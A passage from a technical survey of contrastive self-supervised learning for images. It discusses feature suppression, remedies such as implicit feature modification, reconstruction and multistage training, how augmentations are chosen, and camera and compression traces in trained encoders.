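Color alone provides three-quarters of the possible reduction in loss at a temperature of 0.5 but only a third at 0.05, so the lower temperature leaves much more to gain from shape and texture.

### Lower loss with worse features

Proposition 1 raises the possibility that a lower loss goes with worse features for some tasks. To look for this, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature's 100,000 images, varying the temperature and the way negatives were chosen. They left out color jitter and grayscale so that color remained usable. They trained seven more encoders on STL-digits, which consists of STL-10 photographs with nine copies of an MNIST digit on each.

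Encoders with a lower loss were better at classifying color and digits but worse at classifying shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. They apparently used the easier features as shortcuts.

These are correlations between encoders trained in different ways. Robinson and colleagues calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5, because losses at different temperatures aren't comparable. But an encoder trained at a lower temperature had been minimizing a different loss, so it would tend to have a higher loss at 0.5 whatever it had learned. The result is a good reason not to choose between training settings by their loss, though it doesn't show that a single encoder gets worse at recognizing shapes as its own loss falls. The STL-digits result also rests on only seven encoders, with one run for each setting.

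### Harder negatives and their price

If color is enough to find the partner, one remedy is to use negatives of the same color. Robinson and colleagues tried two ways of giving such hard negatives more weight. They lowered the temperature and used a sampling method that favors negatives whose outputs are close to that of the view being matched.

Both changes improved the encoder's recognition of shape and texture on Trifeature but worsened its recognition of color. Easy negatives had the opposite effect. On STL-digits, training with the easiest settings made the encoder worse at recognizing the photographed objects than it was with random weights.

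Their second proposition gives a reason for the trade-off. Suppose the two views and all the negatives in each comparison share one color, which may differ between comparisons. Color then can't help the encoder match the two views. To separate images of the same color as well as possible, the encoder has to spread the red images over the whole sphere, and the blue images too. The outputs for red and blue images therefore have the same distribution, which is the definition of suppression. Reserving part of the sphere for each color would preserve the color but leave less room for separating images within it.

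Real hard negatives only resemble the view being matched, so they should weaken the old feature but may not erase it. The trade-off also doesn't always occur. *Learning the Unlearned* trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures, and color accuracy was 100% at all of them. Shape accuracy rose from 44% at a temperature of 0.5 to 81% at 0.25, then fell to 66% at 0.1.

### Which minimum does training find?

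Robinson and colleagues' propositions describe the best encoders but not how training reaches them. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* argues that training may get stuck first. If an encoder has the lowest loss possible with 50 outputs, adding 150 outputs that are always zero leaves the similarities between images, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient is still zero, so training could stop there even though the larger encoder has no more information than the smaller one. The paper also calculates that the lowest achievable loss hardly falls beyond about 200 outputs, so the loss at such a point can be very close to the true minimum.

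However, the proof allows these points to be either local minima or saddle points. At a saddle point, the loss still falls in some direction, which random variation in training often helps a network find. The argument therefore shows how training could get stuck with missing features, but not that it usually does.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, gave a different answer, which is that training prefers the simplest of the encoders with the lowest loss. They analyzed a linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b, with p outputs. Each of their artificial images is a sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, one of K − 2 irrelevant features and some noise:

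x = yφ₁v₁ + sφ₂v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + noise.

The v's are perpendicular directions, the φ's are the strengths of the features, and y, s and ρ are each randomly 1 or −1. For example, y could separate dogs from cats, s fluffy animals from smooth ones, and ρ grass backgrounds from forest backgrounds.

Instead of InfoNCE, they used the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyze:

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

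In this model, if an encoder has fewer outputs than there are features, each output lowers the loss by the same amount whichever feature it encodes. An encoder that represents the class and one that leaves it out can therefore both reach the minimum. But their weights can differ in size, because a feature with variance λ across the images needs a weight of 1/√λ to produce an output with variance 1. The feature therefore adds 1/λ to the sum of squared weights, so a background with variance 1 adds 1 and a class with variance 0.25 adds 4.

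Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights therefore represents the p features with the largest variances, counting the constant b as a feature with variance 1. If the class isn't one of those p features, this encoder doesn't represent it at all. An irrelevant feature that appears in only one image out of K − 2 has its variance divided by K − 2, so a rare background has to be strong to displace the class.

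Xue and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent finds the encoder with the smallest weights, and they note that researchers still disagree about which solutions it tends to find in problems of this type. Their simulations did match the theory. They set the variance of the class feature to 0.64 and gradually increased the variance of one irrelevant feature. The encoder stopped representing the class when the irrelevant feature's variance exceeded 0.64. When the two variances were equal, the encoder could learn either feature.

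Their experiments with labels also show that a network can discard features it has already learned. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss that treats all images in the same broad group, out of 20, as matches. Accuracy on the 100 finer categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad groups kept rising. The labels directly encourage the network to ignore differences within a group, so this result may not carry over to training without labels.

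### When more outputs help

Both the theory and Wu and colleagues' definition of suppression suggest that an encoder with more outputs should suppress fewer features. Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added. Widening the network, which also gave it more outputs, raised accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5% on the 100 categories and from 23.5% to 57.4% on the 20 broad groups. Wider networks usually learn better features anyway, so reduced suppression may explain only part of this gain.

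Xue and colleagues also proved that more outputs don't always help. When each image has a unique irrelevant feature, and augmentation leaves that feature alone but slightly changes the class feature, the encoder with the smallest weights ignores the class however many outputs it has. In their experiment with 15 random bits on MNIST, enlarging the encoder did not solve the problem.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* found that doubling SimCLR's outputs from 512 to 1,024 also failed to help on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on randomly chosen photographs. Digit recognition accuracy went from 16.0% to 15.8%, while guessing would give about 10%. The paper presents this as support for its argument about local minima, but Xue and colleagues' second result also predicts it. Under either explanation, enlarging the encoder is a poor substitute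 for augmentation that disrupts the easy feature.

### Implicit feature modification

Augmentation is not much use when the easy feature also matters downstream. Robinson and colleagues wanted to make matching harder without deleting any feature from the images. Their method, IFM, does this by changing the encoder's outputs during training. Let v be the output for the view being matched. IFM moves the partner's output away from v and the negatives' outputs toward it:

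v⁺ becomes v⁺ − εv, and v⁻ becomes v⁻ + εv.

These movements raise the loss more than any others of length ε. Because v has length 1, each similarity changes by ε. The program calculates the loss with and without this change and trains on the average.

Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.8, the only negative has 0.6, and the temperature is 0.2. The ordinary loss is

ln(1 + exp((0.6 − 0.8)/0.2)) = 0.313.

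With ε = 0.1, both similarities become 0.7, so the network does no better than chance and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Averaging this with the ordinary loss gives 0.503. The gradient that pushes the pair further apart is about 43% larger than with the ordinary loss alone.

To see what the movement meant, Robinson and colleagues looked up the ImageNet photograph whose output was closest to the moved output. When they started from a photograph of a car, a small movement led to another car of similar color and pose. A larger movement changed the color and pose, and the largest changed the type of vehicle. The lens that Minderer and colleagues trained would have to redraw the image to make such changes.

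IFM doesn't identify the feature the encoder relies on, though. It treats all negatives alike, and its modified loss equals the ordinary loss with every negative repeated exp(2ε/τ) times, or 2.7 times in the example above. In the random-bit experiments, each extra bit required twice as many negatives, so this factor would make up for about 1.4 bits. At a temperature of 0.05, it would make up for 5.8 bits. This limited effect could explain why IFM did not help VSE++ in Bleeker and colleagues' experiments, where the identifiers were enough to tell all the photographs apart.

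On Trifeature, IFM improved recognition of color, shape and texture together at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly but didn't make digit recognition worse.

IFM's gains on ordinary images were small. On ImageNet100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, IFM with the best of three values of ε raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. The paper's text gives the gain as 0.9 points, which matches figures in its appendix (80.5% and 81.4%) but not the 0.7 points in its table. On CIFAR-100, IFM raised accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%.

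IFM helped more with chest scans from 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. A linear model using the encoder's features explained 56.6% of the variation in one measure of lung function when the encoder was trained without IFM and 61.5% with it. For several other outcomes, such as breathlessness, the differences were too small to be reliable.

IFM takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computing time, whereas a method that adversarially perturbs the pixels took six times as long per pass and used twice the memory. But Robinson and colleagues warn that IFM isn't suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, which would include lens fringes and codec traces.

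### Adding reconstruction

*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* combines contrastive learning with reconstruction, the task that had made Chen, Luo and Li's autoencoder keep the digit. In this method, called predictive contrastive learning (PrCL), the program hides several patches of an image, and a second network, the decoder, has to restore the whole image from the encoder's output. The training loss is

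L = L(contrastive) + 10 L(reconstruction),

where the reconstruction loss is the squared error in the pixels. The encoder first trains on reconstruction alone and then on both tasks. After training, researchers discard the decoder, so using the encoder costs no more than before.

PrCL's contrastive part follows MoCo, so MoCo is the fairest comparison. The table lists accuracies measured with the encoder frozen. FairFace is a collection of face photographs labeled with age, gender and ethnicity.

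| Test | MoCo (%) | PrCL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful-Moving-MNIST, digit | 15.7 | 88.3 |
| Colorful-Moving-MNIST, background | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| FairFace, age | 44.5 | 50.0 |
| FairFace, gender | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| FairFace, ethnicity | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| ImageNet, all augmentations | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, random crops only | 59.0 | 64.1 |

Reconstruction recovered nearly all the information about the digit but lowered accuracy on the background by two points. On faces, it improved accuracy on age and gender and lowered accuracy on ethnicity by less than a point. It made no difference on ImageNet with the usual augmentations, but it added about five points when random crops were the only augmentation. Reconstruction and color distortion apparently guard against some of the same problems. Reconstruction was not enough by itself, as an encoder trained only to fill in missing patches reached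 43.7% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet results also show that SimCLR's use of negatives can't fully explain why it depends more on color distortion than BYOL does. Grill and colleagues had proposed that explanation, but MoCo uses negatives too, and with random crops alone it lost only 12.1 points, slightly less than BYOL had.

When the researchers retrained the whole network with labels, PrCL's advantage on the digits almost disappeared (93.3% versus 92.7%). Feature suppression seems to matter most for people who use an encoder as it is or have too few labels to retrain it.

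Reconstruction is also biased, because the squared error depends on how many pixels a feature affects. The digits in these images are easy to see, and omitting them makes many pixels wrong. Omitting an object that covers 1% of a photograph would add far less to the error, even if the downstream task depended only on that object. The paper acknowledges the opposite problem, that the encoder may keep unnecessary details.

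### Training in stages

Multistage contrastive learning, the method in *Learning the Unlearned*, accepts that hard negatives make an encoder lose its old features, and keeps the old encoder:

1. Train an encoder in the usual way.
2. Group the training images by their outputs, using k-means clustering. If the encoder has learned mostly color, the groups will differ mostly in color.
3. Train another encoder, taking the negatives for each image only from its own group. Color no longer helps much, so the encoder has to use something else.
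4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using only negatives that have shared a group with the image in every earlier stage.
5. Join the outputs of all the encoders into one long vector.

Robinson and colleagues' second proposition implies that the encoder in step 3 should suppress the features its negatives share with the image. This is harmless here because an earlier encoder still represents those features.

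*Learning the Unlearned* compared this method with ordinary SimCLR, IFM and two other remedies. One varies the temperature during training. The other, feature dropout by Tamkin and others, alters the images to disrupt the features in use. The last two rows use the same set of images, which combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in a fourth channel. All figures are linear evaluation accuracies in percent.

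| Feature | SimCLR | IFM | Varying temperature | Feature dropout | Multistage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81 | 99 | 93 | 75 | 100 |
| Trifeature, texture | 99 | 99 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Trifeature, color | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Faces, black hair | 84 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 85 |
| Faces, smiling | 75 | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |
| Faces, gender | 94 | 93 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 object | 29 | 11 | 9 | 78 | 87 |
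| MNIST digit | 98 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 99 |

Only the multistage method matched or beat SimCLR on every feature. It averaged 93%, compared with 83% for SimCLR and 82% for IFM. About two-thirds of its lead over SimCLR came from the CIFAR-10 objects.

IFM raised shape accuracy from 81% to 99%, which supports Robinson and colleagues' own results on Trifeature. But when the digit dominated the photograph, IFM left object recognition close to chance. Feature dropout did much better on those images but worse on Trifeature, so neither method is a safe default for someone who doesn't know how strong the competing features are.

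The multistage method had two advantages in this comparison. It trained three encoders for 200 passes each, while SimCLR and IFM each trained one encoder for 200 passes, and its classifier received a vector three times as long. Three ordinary SimCLR encoders with different random starting weights would have been a useful control. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the method with a varying temperature ran for 600 passes and had the lowest average. Extra encoders would not have raised object accuracy from 29% to 87% if they had all failed to represent the photograph.

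The number of stages and clusters also matters. With only two clusters per stage, the encoders did not learn the CIFAR-10 objects until the fifth stage, when accuracy rose abruptly. This may be because dividing images into two groups fixes at most one bit of the digit's information per stage, while the digit's identity holds 3.3 bits and the handwriting adds more. With five clusters, each stage can fix up to 2.3 bits, and three stages were enough.

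More clusters mean fewer negatives in each group. With K clusters in each of N stages, there can be Kᴺ groups, and each should have enough images to fill a batch. Five clusters and three stages give up to 125 groups, or an average of 400 images each in a dataset of 50,000. It is also hard to know when to stop adding stages without labels, because a stage that learns nothing new may be followed by one that does.

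*Learning the Unlearned* also applied the method to CLIP. It started from OpenAI's trained model and ran three more stages of training on 12 million image-text pairs, updating only the last six blocks of the image encoder. This took much less compute than training CLIP from scratch, although the combined image encoder has 75% more parameters. For the larger of two versions of CLIP, the average score rose from 20.0% to 32.6% on MMVP, which tests whether models can match pairs of similar-looking photographs to the right descriptions.

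The scores are consistent with 15 test items for each of nine attributes, so this gain amounts to about 17 more correct answers out of 135. The score for color and appearance doubled from 40.0% to 80.0%. But the score for orientation and direction, which includes telling a rabbit facing left from one facing right, fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, or from four correct answers to one. The paper uses those rabbits as its main example of feature suppression in CLIP. It doesn't report results for a version of CLIP given the same extra training with ordinary negatives, so some of the average gain may come from the additional data and training.

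## What augmentations cost and how they are chosen, since 2020

The methods for recovering suppressed features added little on ordinary photographs when training already used SimCLR's augmentations, so augmentation remains the main defense against shortcuts. Augmentation trains the encoder to ignore whatever it changes, so blocking color as a shortcut also removes a feature that helps tell kinds of flowers or birds apart.

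Since 2020, researchers have looked for a principle for choosing augmentations, and for ways to keep the information they remove or train without most of them. Training without most augmentations has worked surprisingly well, but the best evidence comes from models trained with one method on very large datasets.

### What an encoder loses

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy MoCo loses when rotation is added to its augmentations. They trained encoders on ImageNet100, then trained one linear classifier to recognize objects and another to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph.

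| Training | Rotation accuracy (%) | Object accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated alike | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues' method, with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation to the augmentations lowered the encoder's accuracy at predicting rotation by 17.8 points and made it slightly worse at recognizing objects. The encoder still predicted rotation better than chance (25%), probably because the projection head preserves some of the information that the loss would otherwise remove.

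When both views were rotated by the same angle, training no longer favored discarding the angle, but rotation accuracy barely recovered and object accuracy fell further. Training an encoder on rotated photographs is therefore not enough to make it represent rotation well.

How much ignoring a feature hurts depends on what people want to recognize. Rotation changes the appearance of a flower much less than that of a car. Xiao and colleagues found that ignoring color generally seemed to help in telling broad kinds of animals apart, but could hurt in many categories of flowers and birds.

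### Sharing only what the task needs

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a general principle for choosing views, which they call InfoMin. Two views should share the information that the downstream task needs and as little else as possible. If x is the image, v₁ and v₂ are its views and y is the downstream label, the best views minimize

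I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y).

I denotes mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. Under the condition, each view contains as much information about the label as the whole image does. The encoder can't learn what the task needs if the views share too little, but if they share too much, it also learns irrelevant details, which can make a classifier generalize worse.

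Their experiments mostly fit this account. In one, they cut two 64-pixel patches from a high-resolution photograph and moved the second diagonally away from the first. As the distance grew, accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 rose and then fell, peaking when the patches were 128 pixels apart in each direction. Varying the strength of color jitter or the smallest allowed crop gave the same upside-down U on ImageNet. When they split photographs into color channels and used different channels as the two views, accuracy kept rising as the shared information fell, so they saw only one side of the curve.

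The curves are weaker support for the principle than they look, because Tian and colleagues could not measure mutual information directly. They estimated it as

log K − L,

where K is the number of candidates and L is the contrastive loss. For a fixed K, this is just the pretext loss turned upside down. The curves therefore show that the best encoders come from matching tasks of medium difficulty, much as Noroozi and Favaro had found with jigsaw puzzles.

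Taken literally, the principle also describes views quite unlike SimCLR's. An ImageNet category holds at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. If two views of a photograph shared only the category, a network could not tell the second view from views of other photographs in the same category. A batch of 4,096 contains about four such photographs on average, so the network would pick the right view only about 15% of the time. SimCLR's network picked correctly 87.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Its views must therefore share far more than the category, yet they train a good encoder.

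### When the task is unknown

The main difficulty is that nobody knows y when training a general-purpose encoder. Tian and colleagues showed how much this matters with Colorful-Moving-MNIST, in which each image shows a digit at some position on a background photograph. They controlled which of these three factors the two views shared. The accuracies below come from their reported error rates.

| What the views share | Digit accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) | Position error (pixels) |
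|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 83.2 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Background | 11.4 | 48.3 | 16.1 |
| Position | 42.1 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Digit and position | 85.5 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| All three | 11.2 | 43.7 | 16.2 |

No choice of views was good for all three tasks. When the views shared everything, the encoder recognized backgrounds but did little better than guessing (10%) on digits.

InfoMin doesn't predict this last result. It assumes that the encoder keeps everything the views share, so sharing extra information should make the digit harder to classify but not remove it from the representation, whereas here the background suppressed the digit. Reducing shared information may therefore help mainly by removing an easy feature that competes with the useful ones, which differs from InfoMin's explanation.

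Tian and colleagues also used the principle to build a stronger set of augmentations, which included RandAugment and a jigsaw task. A model trained with this set for 200 passes through ImageNet reached 70.1% accuracy in linear evaluation, compared with 67.5% for MoCo-v2. After 800 passes, it reached 73.0%. But they chose these augmentations for recognizing objects in photographs, so the gain doesn't show how to choose augmentations for an unknown task.

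### A theorem about content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what an encoder learns if training goes perfectly. They describe each image by a set of hidden variables with two parts. Content, c, is everything that augmentation leaves alone, and style, s, is everything it can change. An image and its augmented copy are

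x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃),

where f turns the hidden variables into pixels. The encoder g minimizes

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

Like InfoNCE with unlimited negatives, this aims to match the outputs for the two views and to spread outputs evenly over the available space, which maximizes the entropy H.

The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimizes this objective gives an output h(c), where h is invertible. In other words, the output contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof has three main steps:

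1. An encoder that outputs only the content, rescaled to spread evenly, makes the first term zero and the entropy as large as possible. Every other encoder that minimizes the objective must do both of these things too.
2. If an encoder's output depended on a style variable, some augmentations would change the output and make the first term positive. The output therefore can't depend on style.
3. If the encoder dropped or merged some of the content, its outputs could not spread evenly over every dimension. It must therefore keep all of the content.

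The assumptions are strong. The function f must be smooth and invertible, and the hidden variables must be continuous, with no gaps in the combinations that occur. Augmentation must never change the content and must have some chance of changing every style variable. The encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and training must find the true minimum with unlimited data.

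The number of outputs explains why this theorem doesn't contradict Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can reach the minimum loss while suppressing a feature. In their model, a single feature can fill the whole output space, leaving no room for the others. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with too few outputs learned only a mixture of the content, while one with too many encoded style in the spare outputs.

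"Content" here means everything the two views share, even if it has nothing to do with the picture's subject. If the augmentations never change color, color is content, and so is a lens fringe or a watermark that remains in both views. The theorem therefore predicts that a perfect encoder will keep these cues along with the rest of the content.

### Testing the theorem on rendered objects

To see what common augmentations do in practice, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of objects, including teapots, hares and dragons, under colored light. They knew the value of every hidden variable, including the hue of the object and the background. They trained encoders with InfoNCE and measured how well each variable could be predicted from the encoders' output. The table gives the share of variation in hue that these predictions explained (R²), where 1 is perfect.

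| Augmentation | Object class accuracy (%) | Background hue (R²) | Object hue (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color distortion | 42 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Large crops | 28 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Small crops | 14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and color distortion | 97 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 100 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

With small crops alone, the encoder captured the background hue perfectly but recognized the object no better than chance. Adding color distortion reversed this. The experiment supports Chen and colleagues' color-histogram explanation more directly than SimCLR's own ablations do, because it measures what the encoder learned about color. But the shortcut is unusually easy to learn from these images, since each rendered background has a single hue, while a photograph has many colors.

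Three of the five encoders represented the object's class poorly, contrary to the theorem's prediction. None of these augmentations changes the class, so it should count as content and every encoder should represent it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, including that class isn't continuous and that real training doesn't reach the true minimum.

Another reason they give is that altering pixels differs from altering one hidden variable. When they made views by changing the hues in the renderer instead of distorting the finished image, class accuracy was 100%. Color distortion produces color combinations that the renderer never would, and instead of the class, the encoder may record some property of the distorted images that stays constant.

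Style may still be predictable from the output of an encoder that discards it, if style is related to content. In simulations where style depended on content, the encoder's output explained 80% of the variation in style, compared with 7% when everything was independent. Similarly, if most roses in a collection are red, the output of an encoder that recognizes roses but ignores color can be used to guess that a rose is red, although it would not help distinguish a red rose from a white one.

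### A separate space for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues tried to keep the information that augmentation removes. Their method, leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), gives the encoder several projection heads. One head learns to ignore all augmentations, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one.

Suppose the augmentations are rotation and color jitter. The program makes one view of a photograph and three others to compare with it. One of the three has its own angle and colors, another has the same angle as the first view, and the last has the same color change as the first view. In the color-sensitive space, the view with the same color change is the right match and the other two count as negatives, even though they show the same photograph, so the encoder has to keep track of color to tell them apart. The loss is the average over all the spaces, so the shared encoder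 has to retain information about every augmentation.

In the table, "shared" means the output of the common encoder, a vector the same length as MoCo's. "Joined" means the features of all the heads combined into a longer vector. The flower classifiers were trained on ten labeled examples per category.

| Training | iNaturalist species (%) | Birds (%) | Flowers (%) | ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
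| MoCo with color jitter | 36.2 | 36.7 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| LooC with color jitter and rotation, shared | 44.0 | 39.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| LooC with color jitter and rotation, joined | 46.1 | 39.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

LooC helped most on iNaturalist, a collection of about 1,000 species, where it beat MoCo by up to 9.9 points. This fits the idea that ordinary contrastive training discards details that distinguish similar species. But LooC also used rotation, and the MoCo encoder in this comparison did not, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping color.

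LooC's separate spaces also did not stop an unhelpful augmentation from lowering accuracy. The shared encoder scored 79.2% on ImageNet100, about the same as MoCo with ordinary rotation (79.4%). LooC with rotation did worse than MoCo on photographs with noise, blur and other damage (42.7% to 48.2%), but better on photographs of objects at unusual angles (34.2% to 29.2%). Someone choosing augmentations for LooC still has to consider the downstream task.

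The color-sensitive space also partly restores the shortcut that color jitter prevents. Its matching views get the same color change, so the network can use color to rule out views of other photographs. LooC relies on its other heads, which have to match views with different colors, to make the encoder learn more than color.

*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music and simplifies how the program makes views. The program records which augmentations each excerpt received. It treats two views of an excerpt as a match in the space for a given augmentation only if neither received that augmentation. *InfoNCE* (2024), a theoretical study of the loss, describes a close relative of LooC with a single output space. It also describes a variant by Zhang and Ma that applies augmentations cumulatively and computes the loss at several depths of the network.

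### Learned views and destroyed labels

Views can also be learned. Tian and colleagues trained a network to convert a photograph's colors into a new color space, then split the new channels into two views. They trained the network to minimize the information the views share, while training two encoders to match the views. The table gives accuracy on STL-10 when the original colors are encoded either as red, green and blue or as YDbDr, which has one channel for brightness and two for color.

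| How the program made the views | From RGB (%) | From YDbDr (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 81.5 | 86.6 |
| Learned without labels | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Learned with 5,000 labeled images | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| Learned with labeled and unlabeled images | 86.0 | 87.0 |

Without labels, the results from RGB varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The network usually removed too much information because it had no training signal for what the downstream task needed. Combining labels with unlabeled images fixed this, but the best learned views were only 0.4 points better than ordinary YDbDr channels, which require no training to produce.

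*Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether views need to preserve the label. It points out that an encoder completely invariant to brightness would be useless. Any photograph can be darkened to solid black, where all photographs look alike, so the encoder would have to give every photograph the same output. Viewmaker networks, described earlier, train good encoders even though the changes they learn can destroy the information needed for the label.

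*Feature Dropout* offers an alternative explanation, that augmentations work by hiding easy features some of the time. Suppose a digit on a photograph provides 10 of the 13 bits needed to find the right partner. If the augmentation hides the digit in half of the pairs, the digit can lower the average loss by at most 5 bits. The network then has much more to gain from learning about the photograph, but still has a reason to learn the digit. The paper proves a version of this for a linear model, in which label-destroying views help if the goal is to avoid learning one feature at the expense of others.

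This violates Tian and colleagues' condition that every view should contain as much information about the label as the image does. But it fits their Colorful-Moving-MNIST results better than it fits their theory, because in those results one feature displaces another.

The comparison in *Learning the Unlearned* fits this explanation. Feature dropout helped greatly on photographs dominated by a digit but made results worse on Trifeature, where SimCLR already represented all three features fairly well.

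### Training with little beyond cropping

In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) removed most augmentations from DINOv2. Like BYOL, DINOv2 uses no negatives and trains a student network to predict the output of a slowly changing teacher network. It also includes a masked prediction task, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches.

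They compared four ways of making views:

- **Original** uses random cropping and resizing, mirroring, blurring and several kinds of color change, applied separately to each view.
- **Shared** applies the same color changes and other distortions to all views of an image, but crops each view differently.
- **Crop and resize** only crops the image at random and resizes the crops.
- **Crop** resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cuts out pieces without changing their scale.

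The table gives linear evaluation results for a large vision transformer trained on 142 million images.

| Views | ImageNet (%) | iNaturalist (%) | ImageNet, no masked task (%) | iNaturalist, no masked task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 74.1 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 71.1 | 82.6 | 71.3 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 69.8 |

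Removing every augmentation except cropping and masking lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one point, compared with 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 for BYOL in similar tests. The drop was larger without the masked task, especially on iNaturalist, where it reached 4.9 points.

The iNaturalist results fit poorly with the claim that color distortion harms species recognition. If the harm were large, encoders trained without color distortion should have done better there, but they did worse. Results on other collections were mixed. With cropping alone, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.1% on traffic signs but fell from 80.1% to 76.9% on logos, and results improved slightly on most of the chest x-ray collections.

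### Does this contradict the color-histogram account?

The Shared condition is the strongest test because it leaves color available as a shortcut. All views of an image have the same tint, which might even make them easier to match by color, much like the random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to their images. If the network relied on color, its encoder should be poor. But the Shared encoder was only 1.3 points behind the Original one when trained on ImageNet and 0.4 points behind when trained on the largest dataset. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to the training images, and only secondarily by teaching the encoder to ignore certain changes.

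This is convincing for DINOv2 but doesn't show that SimCLR never used color. DINOv2's student has to predict the teacher's whole output, which is why, according to Grill and colleagues, BYOL depends less on color distortion. On the rendered objects, by contrast, an InfoNCE encoder learned the background hue and nothing useful about the object's class. Moutakanni and colleagues did not test how much their encoders had learned about color histograms, nor did they train SimCLR on 142 million images.

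The amount of data also matters, which the histogram account doesn't easily explain. The number of candidates in contrastive learning depends on the batch, so a larger dataset wouldn't by itself make color less useful for matching. A lack of variety in the training data explains the effect better. Without distortions, the encoder got worse with longer training on ImageNet, as it would if it were overfitting, but kept improving on the larger datasets. Larger models also needed augmentation more: the gap between the usual augmentations and the best version without them grew from 0.6 points for the smaller models to 1.5 for the largest.

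When DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet with only cropping and resizing, its accuracy depended heavily on the training settings. It reached 49.6% with settings chosen for large datasets, 74.2% when only the learning rate was changed, and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet. If the settings in the SimCLR and BYOL tests were similarly unsuited to training without color distortion, some of the accuracy those methods lost was due to the settings rather than to shortcuts.

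The histogram explanation therefore probably holds for contrastive losses such as SimCLR's, though color may account for less of the drop than the original ablations suggest. It doesn't hold for every method that compares views.

### Camera and compression traces

An encoder that recognizes objects well may still represent low-level cues. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 trained encoders for traces of cameras and image processing. They compressed, sharpened or resized photographs in different ways, then trained a linear classifier to identify the treatment from the encoder's output. The encoders were either networks trained with labels, self-supervised networks such as DINOv2, or networks such as CLIP that learned from images and captions.

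Encoders trained with captions kept the most information, and self-supervised encoders generally kept the least. With some of the caption-trained encoders, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, out of six, more than 80% of the time. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest for the classifier to identify, but its accuracy was still well above chance with the best encoders trained with captions or labels. Noroozi and colleagues had tried to hide this kind of trace in their counting task.

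To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data. They masked the central 95% of each image so that the subject couldn't reveal the camera. With every encoder trained with captions, a classifier identified the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. Accuracy exceeded 30% for some of these encoders, but for none of the self-supervised ones.

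These traces can interfere with recognition. In one test, the program classified a photograph by finding the training images with the most similar outputs. Accuracy changed considerably when only the training images of the right category, or only those of the other categories, had the same compression as the test photograph. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the training images had one level of compression and the test photograph had another. Ordinary robustness tests use this last arrangement, so they would miss the problem.

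Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one from the other kind of camera. Some encoders were nearly perfect when all the wrong candidates also came from the other kind of camera, but fell below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same kind as the given photograph.

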